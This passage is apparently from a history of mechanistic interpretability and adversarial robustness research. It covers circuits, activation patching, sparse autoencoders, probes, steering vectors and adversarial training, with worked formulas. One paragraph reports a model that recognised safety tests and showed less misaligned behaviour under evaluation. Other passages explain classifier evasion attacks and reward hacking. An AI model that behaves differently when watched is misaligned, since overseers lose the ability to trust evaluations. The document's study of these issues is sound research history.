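A circuit is a group of connected components that together carry out some function. In the first post of the Circuits thread, Olah and his colleagues examined a neuron in an image classifier that detected cars. They read its weights and found that window detectors excited it when the windows were near the top of the region it responded to and suppressed it when they were near the bottom. For wheel detectors, the positions were reversed. A saliency map could have shown that the wheels mattered, but not how the network combined them with the rest of the car. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that the circuits approach was new in computer vision.

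Language researchers had come closer to analyzing circuits. Yair Lakretz and colleagues (2019) studied how an LSTM, an older kind of language network, makes a verb agree with a distant subject, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". They found two neurons that stored whether the subject was singular or plural until the verb arrived, and showed that the network made more agreement errors when one of them was removed. They also found neurons that tracked sentence structure, and examined their connections to the neurons that stored number. This was in effect a small circuit, and the researchers were interested in linguistics and neuroscience.

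In 2021 Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, turned to transformers, the networks behind current language models. Their best-known discovery is the induction head. Suppose a text mentions "Harry Potter" and later has "Harry" again:

1. At the word "Potter", a head in an early layer adds the information that the previous word was "Harry".
2. At the second "Harry", a head in a later layer looks for positions that carry this information and finds "Potter".
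3. The later head raises the probability that "Potter" comes next.

The head looks for a match by comparing a query vector q, computed from the current word, with a key vector k for each earlier position. The share of attention that position j receives is

attention(j) = exp(q·kⱼ) / Σ exp(q·kᵢ)

If q·k is 4 for "Potter" and 0 for 20 other positions, "Potter" receives e⁴/(e⁴ + 20), or about 73% of the attention.

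The later head depends on the earlier head's output, so a single-layer transformer can't form an induction head of this kind. Catherine Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that induction heads appear during a short period early in training, when models also abruptly get better at using earlier text.

Language researchers had already catalogued the behaviour of individual attention heads. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the Anthropic work went further by explaining how pairs of heads interact, and it excited researchers in the older tradition too. Nobody seems to have described induction heads before that work.

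### Activation patching

A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, not that the network uses it. Activation patching tests for use by overwriting part of the network while it runs. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used this method to locate gender bias in language models. For a sentence such as "The nurse said that", it works as follows:

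1. Run the model on the sentence and record the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word.
2. Run it on "The man said that" and save the activations.
3. Run the nurse sentence again, but overwrite one neuron or attention head with its saved value from the other sentence.
4. Calculate how much the ratio of "he" to "she" has changed.

The effect that passes through the overwritten component is

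indirect effect = (new ratio / original ratio) − 1

Suppose the model gives "he" a probability of 3% and "she" 24%, a ratio of 0.125. Overwriting one head changes the probabilities to 6% and 20%, a ratio of 0.3. The indirect effect is 0.3/0.125 − 1 = 1.4, a 140% increase in the ratio. If replacing "nurse" with "man" in the text itself raises the ratio to 12.5, the total effect is 12.5/0.125 − 1 = 99, and this head alone accounts for very little of it.

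Vig and colleagues, who worked at Salesforce, Harvard and the Technion, found that the bias was concentrated in a small part of the network, and that different components could strengthen or weaken it. The theory they used, causal mediation analysis, came from statistics, where researchers use it to separate the routes by which a treatment affects an outcome.

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) used similar swaps to test whether BERT had learned that negation reverses entailment. If someone is waltzing, they are dancing, but if someone is not dancing, they are not waltzing. A simple program for this task would first work out which word is more general and then check for negation. Geiger and colleagues moved activations from one example to another and checked whether BERT's answer changed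 as it would if those activations held the relation between the two words. The answer changed this way for a substantial part of the data.

Both papers appeared in April 2020, a month after the Circuits thread began and well before Olah's group began studying language models. Safety-motivated researchers later used patching heavily. In 2022, Redwood Research, a safety organisation, used a version of it to find a circuit of 26 attention heads that lets GPT-2 complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". But safety-motivated researchers did not always know where the method came from. In a popular guide from 2022, Neel Nanda, who now heads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, credited it to ROME, an academic paper from that year on editing facts stored in a model. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that he also classified patching as mechanistic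 but ROME, which relies on it, as not mechanistic.

The newcomers did make patching faster. If a model has 10,000 components, testing each one separately takes 10,000 runs. In 2023 Nanda proposed attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂y/∂a

Here a is the original activation, a′ its replacement and y the output being measured. The estimate requires two ordinary runs and one backward pass to calculate the gradients. Saliency maps use the same kind of gradients, so research called "mechanistic" was now using a tool from the work Olah had wanted to leave behind.

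The basic method therefore owes nothing to the safety community, which took it up about two years later and extended it.

### Sparse dictionaries

Neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron responds to several unrelated things, a property that researchers call polysemanticity. One explanation is superposition. A network may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations, so that several concepts share each neuron. Dictionary learning tries to recover the directions by writing the activations x as a sum of a few of them:

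x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The directions d are the dictionary, and each f is the strength of one concept. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns both by minimising

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term penalises errors, and the second, with a weight of λ, penalises using too many concepts.

For example, two neurons could represent three concepts with directions 120° apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). If only the second concept is present, with a strength of 2, the activations are about (−1, 1.73). The three directions add up to zero, so strengths of 1, 3 and 1 would produce the same activations as 0, 2 and 0. The method chooses 0, 2 and 0 because the penalty favors the smaller total strength, which is 2 rather than 5.

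Neuroscientists developed sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field used in 1996 to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to edges. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues at Princeton applied it to word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language system. They found that the vector for "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of separate vectors for its senses, such as the item of clothing and the drawn match, and they broke such vectors down using a dictionary of about 2,000 directions. SPINE, by Anant Subramanian and colleagues (2018), used a sparse autoencoder to convert word vectors into a form whose individual numbers were easier for people to interpret.

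In 2021 Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Olshausen and Yann LeCun applied dictionary learning to the internal activations of BERT. They found directions for particular word senses in the early layers and for longer patterns of text in later ones. LeCun is one of the best-known critics of the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe, so this paper is unusually clear evidence that researchers could start applying dictionary learning to language models without being motivated by safety.

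Two groups motivated by safety published sparse autoencoder papers in autumn 2023. Hoagy Cunningham, Lee Sharkey and colleagues used small open models. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic broke down a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. By May 2024 Anthropic had extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

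The 2023 work was a significant extension of earlier research, which had already introduced the central idea and applied it to transformers. Yun's paper had attracted little follow-up in two years, but the 2023 papers started a boom. Merton described this kind of useful repetition. The safety community probably brought forward large-scale use of the technique by some years, because few academics had access to a commercial model or could afford to train autoencoders on one.

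### Probes and steering

Safety-motivated researchers took over linear probes with little change, but applied them to a different question. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues at Berkeley tried to find out whether a model's activations reveal what is true even when its answers do not. Their probe learns without anyone labelling the correct answers. For each question, it assigns a probability p to the answer "yes" and a probability q to the answer "no", and training minimises

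(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from assigning 50% to both. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Stephen Casper, himself an AI safety researcher at MIT, complained that the paper did not engage with the literature on probes, where others had already trained probes without labels.

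Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. In 2023 Alex Turner and colleagues, who had safety motives, ran GPT-2 on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the difference while the model was writing:

h′ = h + α[h("Love") − h("Hate")]

The constant α sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the text towards hatred.

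Researchers had used the same arithmetic for a decade. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that subtracting the word vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". In 2015 other researchers applied the arithmetic to an image generator, producing a smiling man from pictures of smiling women, unsmiling women and unsmiling men. Nishant Subramani, Nivedita Suresh and Matthew Peters introduced "steering vectors" for language models in 2022. They found each vector by a lengthy optimisation. Turner's method was simpler because it needed only a pair of prompts.

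| Technique | Earlier academic work | Prominent safety-motivated work | Contribution of the later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits in image classifiers | Labelling of single neurons, 2017 | Circuits thread, 2020 | New in computer vision |
| Induction heads | Catalogues of single attention heads, 2019 | Anthropic, 2021–2022 | New result, extending older work |
| Activation patching | Vig and colleagues; Geiger and colleagues, 2020 | Redwood Research, 2022 | Reuse, then faster versions |
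| Sparse dictionaries | Arora, 2016; SPINE, 2018; Yun, 2021 | Cunningham; Anthropic, 2023 | Much larger scale |
| Linear probes | Several groups by 2016 | Burns, 2022 | Old tool, new question |
| Steering | Word vectors, 2013; Subramani, 2022 | Turner, 2023 | Simpler method |

### Two communities

Saphra and Wiegreffe explain this pattern as a historical accident. Mechanistic interpretability began in computer vision, where it was new, and then moved to language models, where another community already had similar goals and methods. The newcomers could easily have missed that community, because machine learning researchers paid little attention to language at the time. Saphra found that at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, more than three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference.

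Many newcomers to interpretability came from outside language processing, and some from outside machine learning. Arguments that language models could threaten human existence had often drawn them in. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, and talked on Discord, Slack and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would help others build dangerous AI. Language researchers who did not read the forums often did not know this work existed, and the newcomers may have taken their absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

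When safety-motivated newcomers began publishing at academic conferences in 2023, language researchers complained publicly. Yonatan Belinkov, one of BlackboxNLP's founders, wrote that a paper on controlling models through their internal representations had ignored about five years of relevant work, including direct precedents. Shauli Ravfogel said that many of the claims in another piece had already been published, and that this was "not atypical". Jacob Andreas joked that it was once again the time of year "when we reinvent probing".

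These complaints come from people with a stake in who gets the credit, so they could be exaggerated. But the dates support them for patching, probes and sparse dictionaries. The complaints are less convincing for induction heads and circuits in image classifiers.

Meanwhile the word "mechanistic" was losing its strict meaning. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses. The strictest covers research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network, and a looser one covers any study of a network's internals. The word can also mean anything produced by the newcomers' community, whatever the method, or all interpretability research. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi have tried to restore a strict meaning by reserving the term for explanations that are, among other things, causal and falsifiable. This would exclude a probe that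 only finds a correlation.

Language researchers adopted the label "mechanistic interpretability" partly because it was useful. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that students need advisers and funders need people to fund. When Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech asked prospective doctoral students which area excited them most, they overwhelmingly named mechanistic interpretability, and he wasn't sure how that had happened. Some of this was only relabelling, but the students' answers suggest that the label was also attracting new people.

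Saphra and Wiegreffe's judgement that the newcomers made the field popular carries weight because it goes against their side's interest in the dispute over credit, but it is still the judgement of two well-placed observers, not a measurement. They also claim that the newcomers account for much of the field's current growth, citing a 2022 survey that Casper co-wrote. By Casper's own count, only one of the survey's 21 subsections was about circuits and only four consisted largely of the safety community's work, which suggests a modest share at that time. The survey predates the boom in sparse autoencoders, so this count is compatible with their claim about current growth, but the survey can't establish that the newcomers drove the growth that followed.

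### Criticism from within

Casper made the fullest version of the complaint from inside the safety community, in his series *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. In the fifth part, *EIS V* (2023), he wrote that he had often heard people advise junior researchers to start projects without reading much of the literature. He had also heard "traditional interpretability" used as a mild insult. He thought the community had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several lines of research as a result.

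Casper's main example is vocabulary. Since about 2012, machine learning researchers had used "entanglement" for the way a network mixes several factors in the same neurons, and had written a lot about how to separate them. Arora's group used "polysemous" and "superposition" in work on word vectors in 2016. In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote about "polysemantic" neurons and superposition, and mentioned the work on entanglement without citing any of it. Casper acknowledges that they knew of this work and that Anthropic discussed it much more thoroughly in 2022, but he thinks the new words left two groups of researchers working on the same problem without reading each other's work.

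Casper also argued that reverse-engineering a network resembles program synthesis, an established field in which computers write programs to match a given behaviour. That field has made little progress on large problems. He wrote that the safety community had avoided the hard part by studying tasks so simple that a person can guess the network's algorithm.

Readers disputed some of this in the comments. One thought "reinventing" was far too strong a word for the resemblance to program synthesis, and pointed out that toy problems have often led to theories that work on real ones. Another defended reframing as valuable in itself. Others added examples, and one pointed out that causal scrubbing, Redwood Research's way of testing explanations by swapping activations, closely resembled work by Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts on when a simple program is a faithful summary of a network.

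Nanda has conceded part of the criticism. In his 2022 guide, he wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste, but he did not give a strict technical definition. On a panel at BlackboxNLP in 2023, he accepted that his community had not engaged with the specialist venues for interpreting language models. That year he was also rewriting his own work for peer review to try to interest more academics.

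The division has since narrowed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) is a joint agenda whose contributors, including Casper, came from safety organisations such as Apollo Research and FAR AI, from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from Harvard, MIT and King's College London.

### When some safety researchers changed course

In 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that the safety community might one day turn away from mechanistic interpretability. They said the field could then lose many researchers and some of its funding, but that other researchers would probably carry on. Part of this has now happened, which partly tests how much the field depends on safety concern.

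In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They would instead choose problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, try the simplest methods first, and measure success on concrete tasks, whether or not the work still counted as mechanistic interpretability.

Sparse autoencoders were a large part of the reason. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations, without knowing how much accuracy would be useful. The autoencoders then often did poorly on practical tasks. For example, the team had expected classifiers built on sparse features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly did not. The team still found autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

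*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, May 2025) reported that DeepMind was giving less priority to mechanistic interpretability as a whole. The DeepMind team describes a narrower decision, to reduce its work on sparse autoencoders.

The successful methods were old. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero, but the model had become good at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. The vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective.

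Other safety researchers kept to the original goal. Within days, Leo Gao of OpenAI replied in a personal capacity in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argued that a fix is more likely to keep working on future models if people understand why it works. As evidence of progress, he noted that Redwood's circuit in GPT-2 had over 1,500 channels across more than two dozen attention heads, while his team could explain similarly complex behaviour with about half a dozen channels and neurons. His team had to train special models to do this, so the comparison is less direct. By 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* described the field as "starting to feel exciting again".

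So the test is incomplete, because the safety community changed direction but did not leave the field. We can still check whether academic work slackened. The BlackboxNLP workshop in November 2025, eight months after DeepMind's retreat from sparse autoencoders, received 99 submissions (BlackboxNLP, 2025). Its organisers put mechanistic interpretability at the top of their list of topics and ran a shared competition on finding circuits. Two papers on the programme were about sparse autoencoders, and Anthropic researchers co-wrote another on software for tracing circuits. The organisers scheduled the next workshop for 2026 in Budapest (BlackboxNLP, *The Ninth Workshop on Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, 2026).

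ACL made explainability the special theme of its July 2026 conference. Of the 124 submissions on the theme, 29 entered the main programme and 27 a secondary collection (ACL, *The 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, 2026). The organisers justified the theme by citing the need for trust, fairness and accountability in areas such as medicine, finance and law. At the same conference, *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined whether interpretability methods can isolate one known concept from others, a question that researchers in both traditions ask.

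These figures show steady activity rather than a boom. BlackboxNLP received only about a third more submissions in 2025 than in 2018, while submissions to ACL as a whole grew almost eightfold between 2018 and 2026, to 12,148. Some interpretability papers had probably moved to the main conferences, which by then had interpretability tracks. The ACL 2026 papers also can't show how academics reacted to DeepMind's announcement, because nearly all of them had entered review by January, about a month after it.

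Researchers had reasons besides preventing catastrophe to continue interpretability work. Amodei, whose concern is largely about dangerous AI, points out that the law requires explanations for some financial decisions, and that interpretability could help scientists learn from models that predict the structure of DNA and proteins. Potts, who helped develop activation patching in 2020, defended the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), writing that success stories were multiplying even though people in the field were used to scepticism or outright dismissal.

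By 2025, partly because of Olah's group, academics were running competitions to find circuits and writing papers on sparse autoencoders. If such work continued after the safety community had left entirely, that would show only that the field no longer needs that community. Without safety-motivated researchers, the older tradition would very probably have survived, but with more probing for grammar and fewer attempts to trace how a whole model computes its answer.

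## Robustness: security research, adversarial examples and the later safety case

Robustness had two academic traditions before the safety community arrived, one in computer security and one in deep learning, whereas interpretability had one. By the end of 2013, researchers in both robustness traditions had worked out how to compute inputs that a neural network would misclassify. The safety community put robustness on its agenda in 2016, so it can't have started the field, but it may have changed what researchers were trying to do.

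### Spam filters and malware detectors

Early spam filters worked well until spammers began to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with punctuation. Engineers then had to keep rebuilding the filters by hand. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues tried to automate the defence by treating spam as a game in which each side responds to the other.

Their filter scores an email on its features, such as the words in it:

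score = Σ ln [P(feature | spam) / P(feature | not spam)]

A spam filter blocks emails that score above a threshold. The spammer looks for the changes that bring the score below the threshold with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than delivery is worth. Suppose an email scores 2 points too high and delivery is worth 3.5 units to the spammer. Misspelling the product's name lowers the score by 2.5 points but loses the spammer 2 units, because some readers won't recognise it. Adding an innocent word loses only 1 unit but lowers the score by just 0.8 points, so the spammer would need three words and lose 3 units. The spammer therefore misspells the name. Engineers can build the same calculation into the filter, so that it also blocks emails that look like disguised spam. In some experiments, this kind of filter did far better than an ordinary one.

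Dalvi and colleagues pointed to the same problem in fraud detection, network security and counter-terrorism, where opponents also adapt. They assumed the spammer knew exactly how the filter worked. In 2005 Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek instead studied spammers who learn about a filter by experimenting on it.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues replaced the spammers' tricks with a general procedure. They calculated how a classifier's score changes with each feature of a file, then altered the file step by step to make it look more harmless. They easily evaded detectors of malicious PDF files. Their motive was security, since they wanted designers to know how a classifier performs under attack before choosing it. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey that Biggio co-wrote, credits this work with first showing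 that attackers can use optimisation to evade learning algorithms. Biggio has a stake in that claim, but the dates support it, since his group presented the paper in September 2013, three months before the first paper on adversarial examples in deep networks.

### Adversarial examples in deep networks

That paper came from researchers at Google, Facebook and two universities. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to understand why networks that perform so well also behave in unexpected ways. Half of their paper is really about interpretability, and argues that random mixtures of neurons are as meaningful as single neurons. In the other half, they took an image x and looked for the smallest change r that makes the network f give a chosen wrong label l:

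minimise |r| subject to f(x + r) = l

For every image they tried, the researchers found a barely visible change that made the network misclassify it. On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of the classifications were still correct. Some of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data.

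*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) states that this discovery had no security motive. Ian Goodfellow worked on both papers, so he was in a position to know. Two other members of Szegedy's team, Ilya Sutskever and Wojciech Zaremba, helped found OpenAI two years later, but the team's paper presents the discovery as a puzzle about neural networks, not as a danger from advanced AI.

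The two discoveries look independent. Biggio and Roli (2017) later traced the connections between the older security research and the work on deep learning in *Wild Patterns*. Citing that review, Gilmer and colleagues say most research on defending deep networks had developed without close links to the security literature. If Szegedy's team had missed the effect, security researchers would probably have extended their attacks to deep image classifiers within a few years.

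### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, the most damaging choice is to move every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the score. The total change is

change in score = −ε Σ|wᵢ| = −εmn

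where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight. The change to each pixel stays the same however large the image is, but the change in the score grows with n.

Suppose a classifier tells 7s from 3s in images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. It gives one image a score of 2, which corresponds to an 88% probability of a 7. Its weights have an average magnitude of 0.05, and an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.1. The attacker can lower the score by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92, to −1.92, which corresponds to an 87% probability of a 3.

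Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large, the typical effect is 0.1 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.14, and the probability of a 7 stays between about 87% and 89%. This is why testing with random noise hadn't revealed the problem. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a real classifier of 3s and 7s with changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

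A deep network isn't linear, but they argued that it is close enough for the same attack to work:

x′ = x + ε sign(∂J/∂x)

Here J measures the network's error. This formula produced the panda that a network labelled a gibbon, with changes of only 0.007 per pixel.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" presented its work as an explanation of adversarial examples and a way to make networks more accurate. Training one network on a mixture of ordinary and altered digits cut its error rate on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network trained the same way had an error rate of about 0.78% on ordinary digits. Its error rate on altered digits was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for a similar network without this training.

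Many networks are made up of linear pieces, and the strict version of this explanation assumes that an image and its altered copy lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they don't, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. But neighbouring pieces can still have similar slopes, so adding up the effects of many small changes may remain a useful approximation.

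### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the defence into a precise optimisation problem:

min over θ of the average of [max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x is an image, y is its correct label and L is the loss, which is high when the network is wrong. S is the set of changes that the attacker may make. The attacker picks the change δ that does the most damage, and the developer picks the weights that keep this damage low on average. Training repeats three steps:

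1. Take a batch of images and alter each one slightly in the direction that increases the loss.
2. Repeat this several times, bringing any pixel that has moved too far back within the permitted range.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images.

The effect is easiest to see with two linear classifiers. The attacker can again change each pixel by 0.1, which lowers the correct label's score, s, by at most 0.1 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The loss is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ).

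| | Large weights | Small weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weights | 39.2 | 10 |
| Score on the original image | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Loss on the original image | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Worst score under attack | −1.92 | 0.5 |
| Worst loss under attack | 2.06 | 0.47 |

Ordinary training favours the classifier with large weights because its loss on the original image is lower. Adversarial training favours the one with small weights, which is slightly less accurate on ordinary images but much more resistant to the permitted changes. Its resistance is guaranteed here because no permitted change can lower the score by more than 1.

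For deep networks, the worst change is too hard to calculate exactly. Mądry and colleagues started their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that it always ended with a similar loss, which suggested that much better attacks of this type would be hard to find. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best network for digits was more than 89% accurate and their network for small colour photographs was 46% accurate.

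"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) justified its research by pointing to self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection. It also argued that adversarial examples show that networks don't learn concepts robustly. It traced its mathematics to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked on similar problems in the 1940s. The paper gained a safety rationale five years later, when a form listed it as protection against "proxy misspecification".

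Safety-motivated researchers contributed to the technical work on defences. Jacob Steinhardt, who had helped write the 2016 safety agenda, developed an early certified defence for neural networks with Aditi Raghunathan and Percy Liang. A certified defence comes with a proof that no permitted change to the input can alter the network's answer. But Eric Wong and Zico Kolter produced a different one at about the same time, so the general idea did not depend on Steinhardt.

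### Dating the growth

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many proposed defences, kept a running list of papers on adversarial examples. Carlini (2018), a reading guide last updated in November 2019, put the list at more than 1,000 papers. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, it had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025. Waseda has continued the list with a program trained on Carlini's choices, and had added 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026. That is about 240 a month, compared with an average of roughly 180 a month between late 2019 and September 2025. The comparison is approximate because the method changed, but research on adversarial examples clearly hasn't faded.

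These totals can't show which year rapid growth began, but a July 2018 paper by Gilmer and colleagues helps narrow it down. It cited 70 papers that presented resistance to small changes in input as a gain in security, and called this work a "torrent". Nearly all of the work had appeared since 2014.

The safety community's agenda came out in June 2016, two and a half years after Szegedy's paper. In February 2017 Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, and four colleagues wrote on the company's blog that adversarial examples were a concrete safety problem that researchers could work on in the short term. That November, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presented a set of simple tests for reinforcement learning agents, including tests of robustness to adversaries and to changed conditions.

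Safety-motivated writing therefore appeared when the field was already growing, and most papers published around that time gave security as their motivation. Some researchers may still have entered the field because of the safety argument. OpenAI and Google Brain employed both prominent researchers motivated by security and prominent researchers motivated by safety, so someone with broader safety concerns could have written a paper that mentioned only security.

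Carlini's list also measures activity, not progress. He complained in *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving?* (2020) that leading conferences were accepting broken defences at a worrying rate. Some of these defences merely interfered with the attack's calculations, despite long arguments in the papers that they worked for other reasons.

### What *Concrete Problems* changed

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed five problems that could lead to accidents, meaning unintended harm from poorly designed systems. One was distributional shift, in which a system encounters data unlike its training data. For example, a cleaning robot trained in a factory might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office pets with soap. Amodei and colleagues wanted systems that often perform well in new conditions and can detect when they are performing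 badly.

They openly treated this as an old problem, and reviewed earlier work from statistics, econometrics and machine learning. One established correction gives each training example a weight of

p*(x) / p₀(x)

where p₀ is how common such examples are in training and p* is how common they will be in use. If noisy recordings make up 10% of a speech system's training data but 50% of what it will hear, each noisy recording counts five times. The correction breaks down when the new conditions are almost absent from the training data, because a few examples then receive enormous weights. It also assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same, which developers can't check without correct answers from the new conditions.

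Amodei and colleagues added a common rationale and a list of experiments. They put distributional shift alongside newer problems such as reward hacking, and argued that all of them would matter more as AI systems became more autonomous. They also wrote that researchers could discuss accidents usefully without invoking superintelligence. This made the agenda easier for other machine learning researchers to accept but its influence harder to trace, because people could work on one of the problems without sharing the concern behind it.

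Adversarial examples had a much smaller place in the agenda. It lists attacks on machine learning systems as a related topic, alongside privacy and fairness. It also mentions adversarial examples in its discussion of reward hacking, out of concern that an agent could exploit the same weakness in a learned reward.

The agenda had more influence on research into robustness to changed conditions. In October 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel published a simple method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and at the start of their paper they cited *Concrete Problems* on classifiers that fail without warning. They showed that a network's confidence is usually lower on unfamiliar inputs, even though the confidence can be badly wrong. One digit classifier's average confidence on random noise was 91%. They also tested speech recognition with background noise, much like an experiment that *Concrete Problems*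 had suggested.

In 2019 Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released a benchmark of photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and digital noise, each at five levels of severity. They found that robustness relative to accuracy had barely improved over several years of progress in image recognition. The benchmark became standard. Hendrycks later co-founded the Center for AI Safety.

Even in this area, other researchers were ahead of the safety agenda or close behind it. Samuel Dodge and Lina Karam published tests of image classifiers on blurred, noisy and compressed pictures in April 2016, two months before the agenda came out. A book on dataset shift had appeared in 2009. Without the agenda, researchers would very probably still have built benchmarks for corrupted images, perhaps a year or two later and with less attention to whether a system can detect when its predictions are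 unreliable.

### The missing attacker

By 2018 most papers on defences assumed that the attacker receives an image at random and may change each pixel only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real attacker who would have to obey these rules and could not find one. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but can visibly crop the picture because viewers won't mind. A malware writer can rewrite most of a program as long as it still does its job.

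An attacker can also leave the image alone and wait for the classifier to make an ordinary mistake. Many defences raised the ordinary error rate, so they made this attack more likely to succeed. Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors here and set out his own view in the paper. He thought it mattered more whether errors were easy to find and repeat, and that developers should weigh the two kinds of error by how often they expect an attack:

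expected error = (1 − p) × ordinary error + p × error under attack

Suppose a defence raises ordinary error from 5% to 10% but lowers error under attack from 95% to 50%. It is worth using if more than 10% of inputs come from attackers. In one real comparison that Goodfellow had published with two colleagues, the threshold was 7.1%.

Gilmer and colleagues also tried different attacks on the digit classifier that Mądry's team had trained, which had withstood every attack limited to small changes. When they altered only the background, with no limit on the size of the change, its accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six attempts. Mądry's team had never claimed protection against such changes, but the result shows that resistance to small changes is little evidence of resistance to anything else. Goodfellow and colleagues had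 intended small changes as a toy problem and hoped that a solution would carry over to harder ones.

Companies were not persuaded either. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations had heard of adversarial examples but lacked tools to deal with them, and one respondent said the subject "looks futuristic". Gilmer and colleagues recommended that researchers either study realistic attackers or present their work as basic research on machine learning.

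### Worst cases without an attacker

Another reason to study adversarial examples doesn't require a malicious person at all. Carlini, Goodfellow, Mądry and others set it out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Suppose a system fails once in a billion uses. The chance that a million random tests will reveal the failure is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.1%

Someone who searches deliberately for a failure might find it quickly. If a capable adversary searches hard and finds nothing, that is much better evidence that the system won't fail by accident. The same paper gives two other reasons for searching this way, to protect against real attackers and to measure how far machines still differ from people.

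The safety case extends the worst-case argument to irreversible harm. In February 2018 Christiano wrote that a powerful AI system might do such harm in a single failure, so good average performance would not be enough. An error rate of one in a billion is tolerable in a photo app, but not in a system that makes billions of decisions, any one of which could cause a disaster. Christiano named adversarial training as a promising approach, along with transparency and formal verification.

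A learned reward fits the adversarial setting even more closely. RLHF can push a model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly by mistake, so training acts like an attacker even though nobody intends harm. More generally, Gilmer and colleagues call adversarial robustness an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target.

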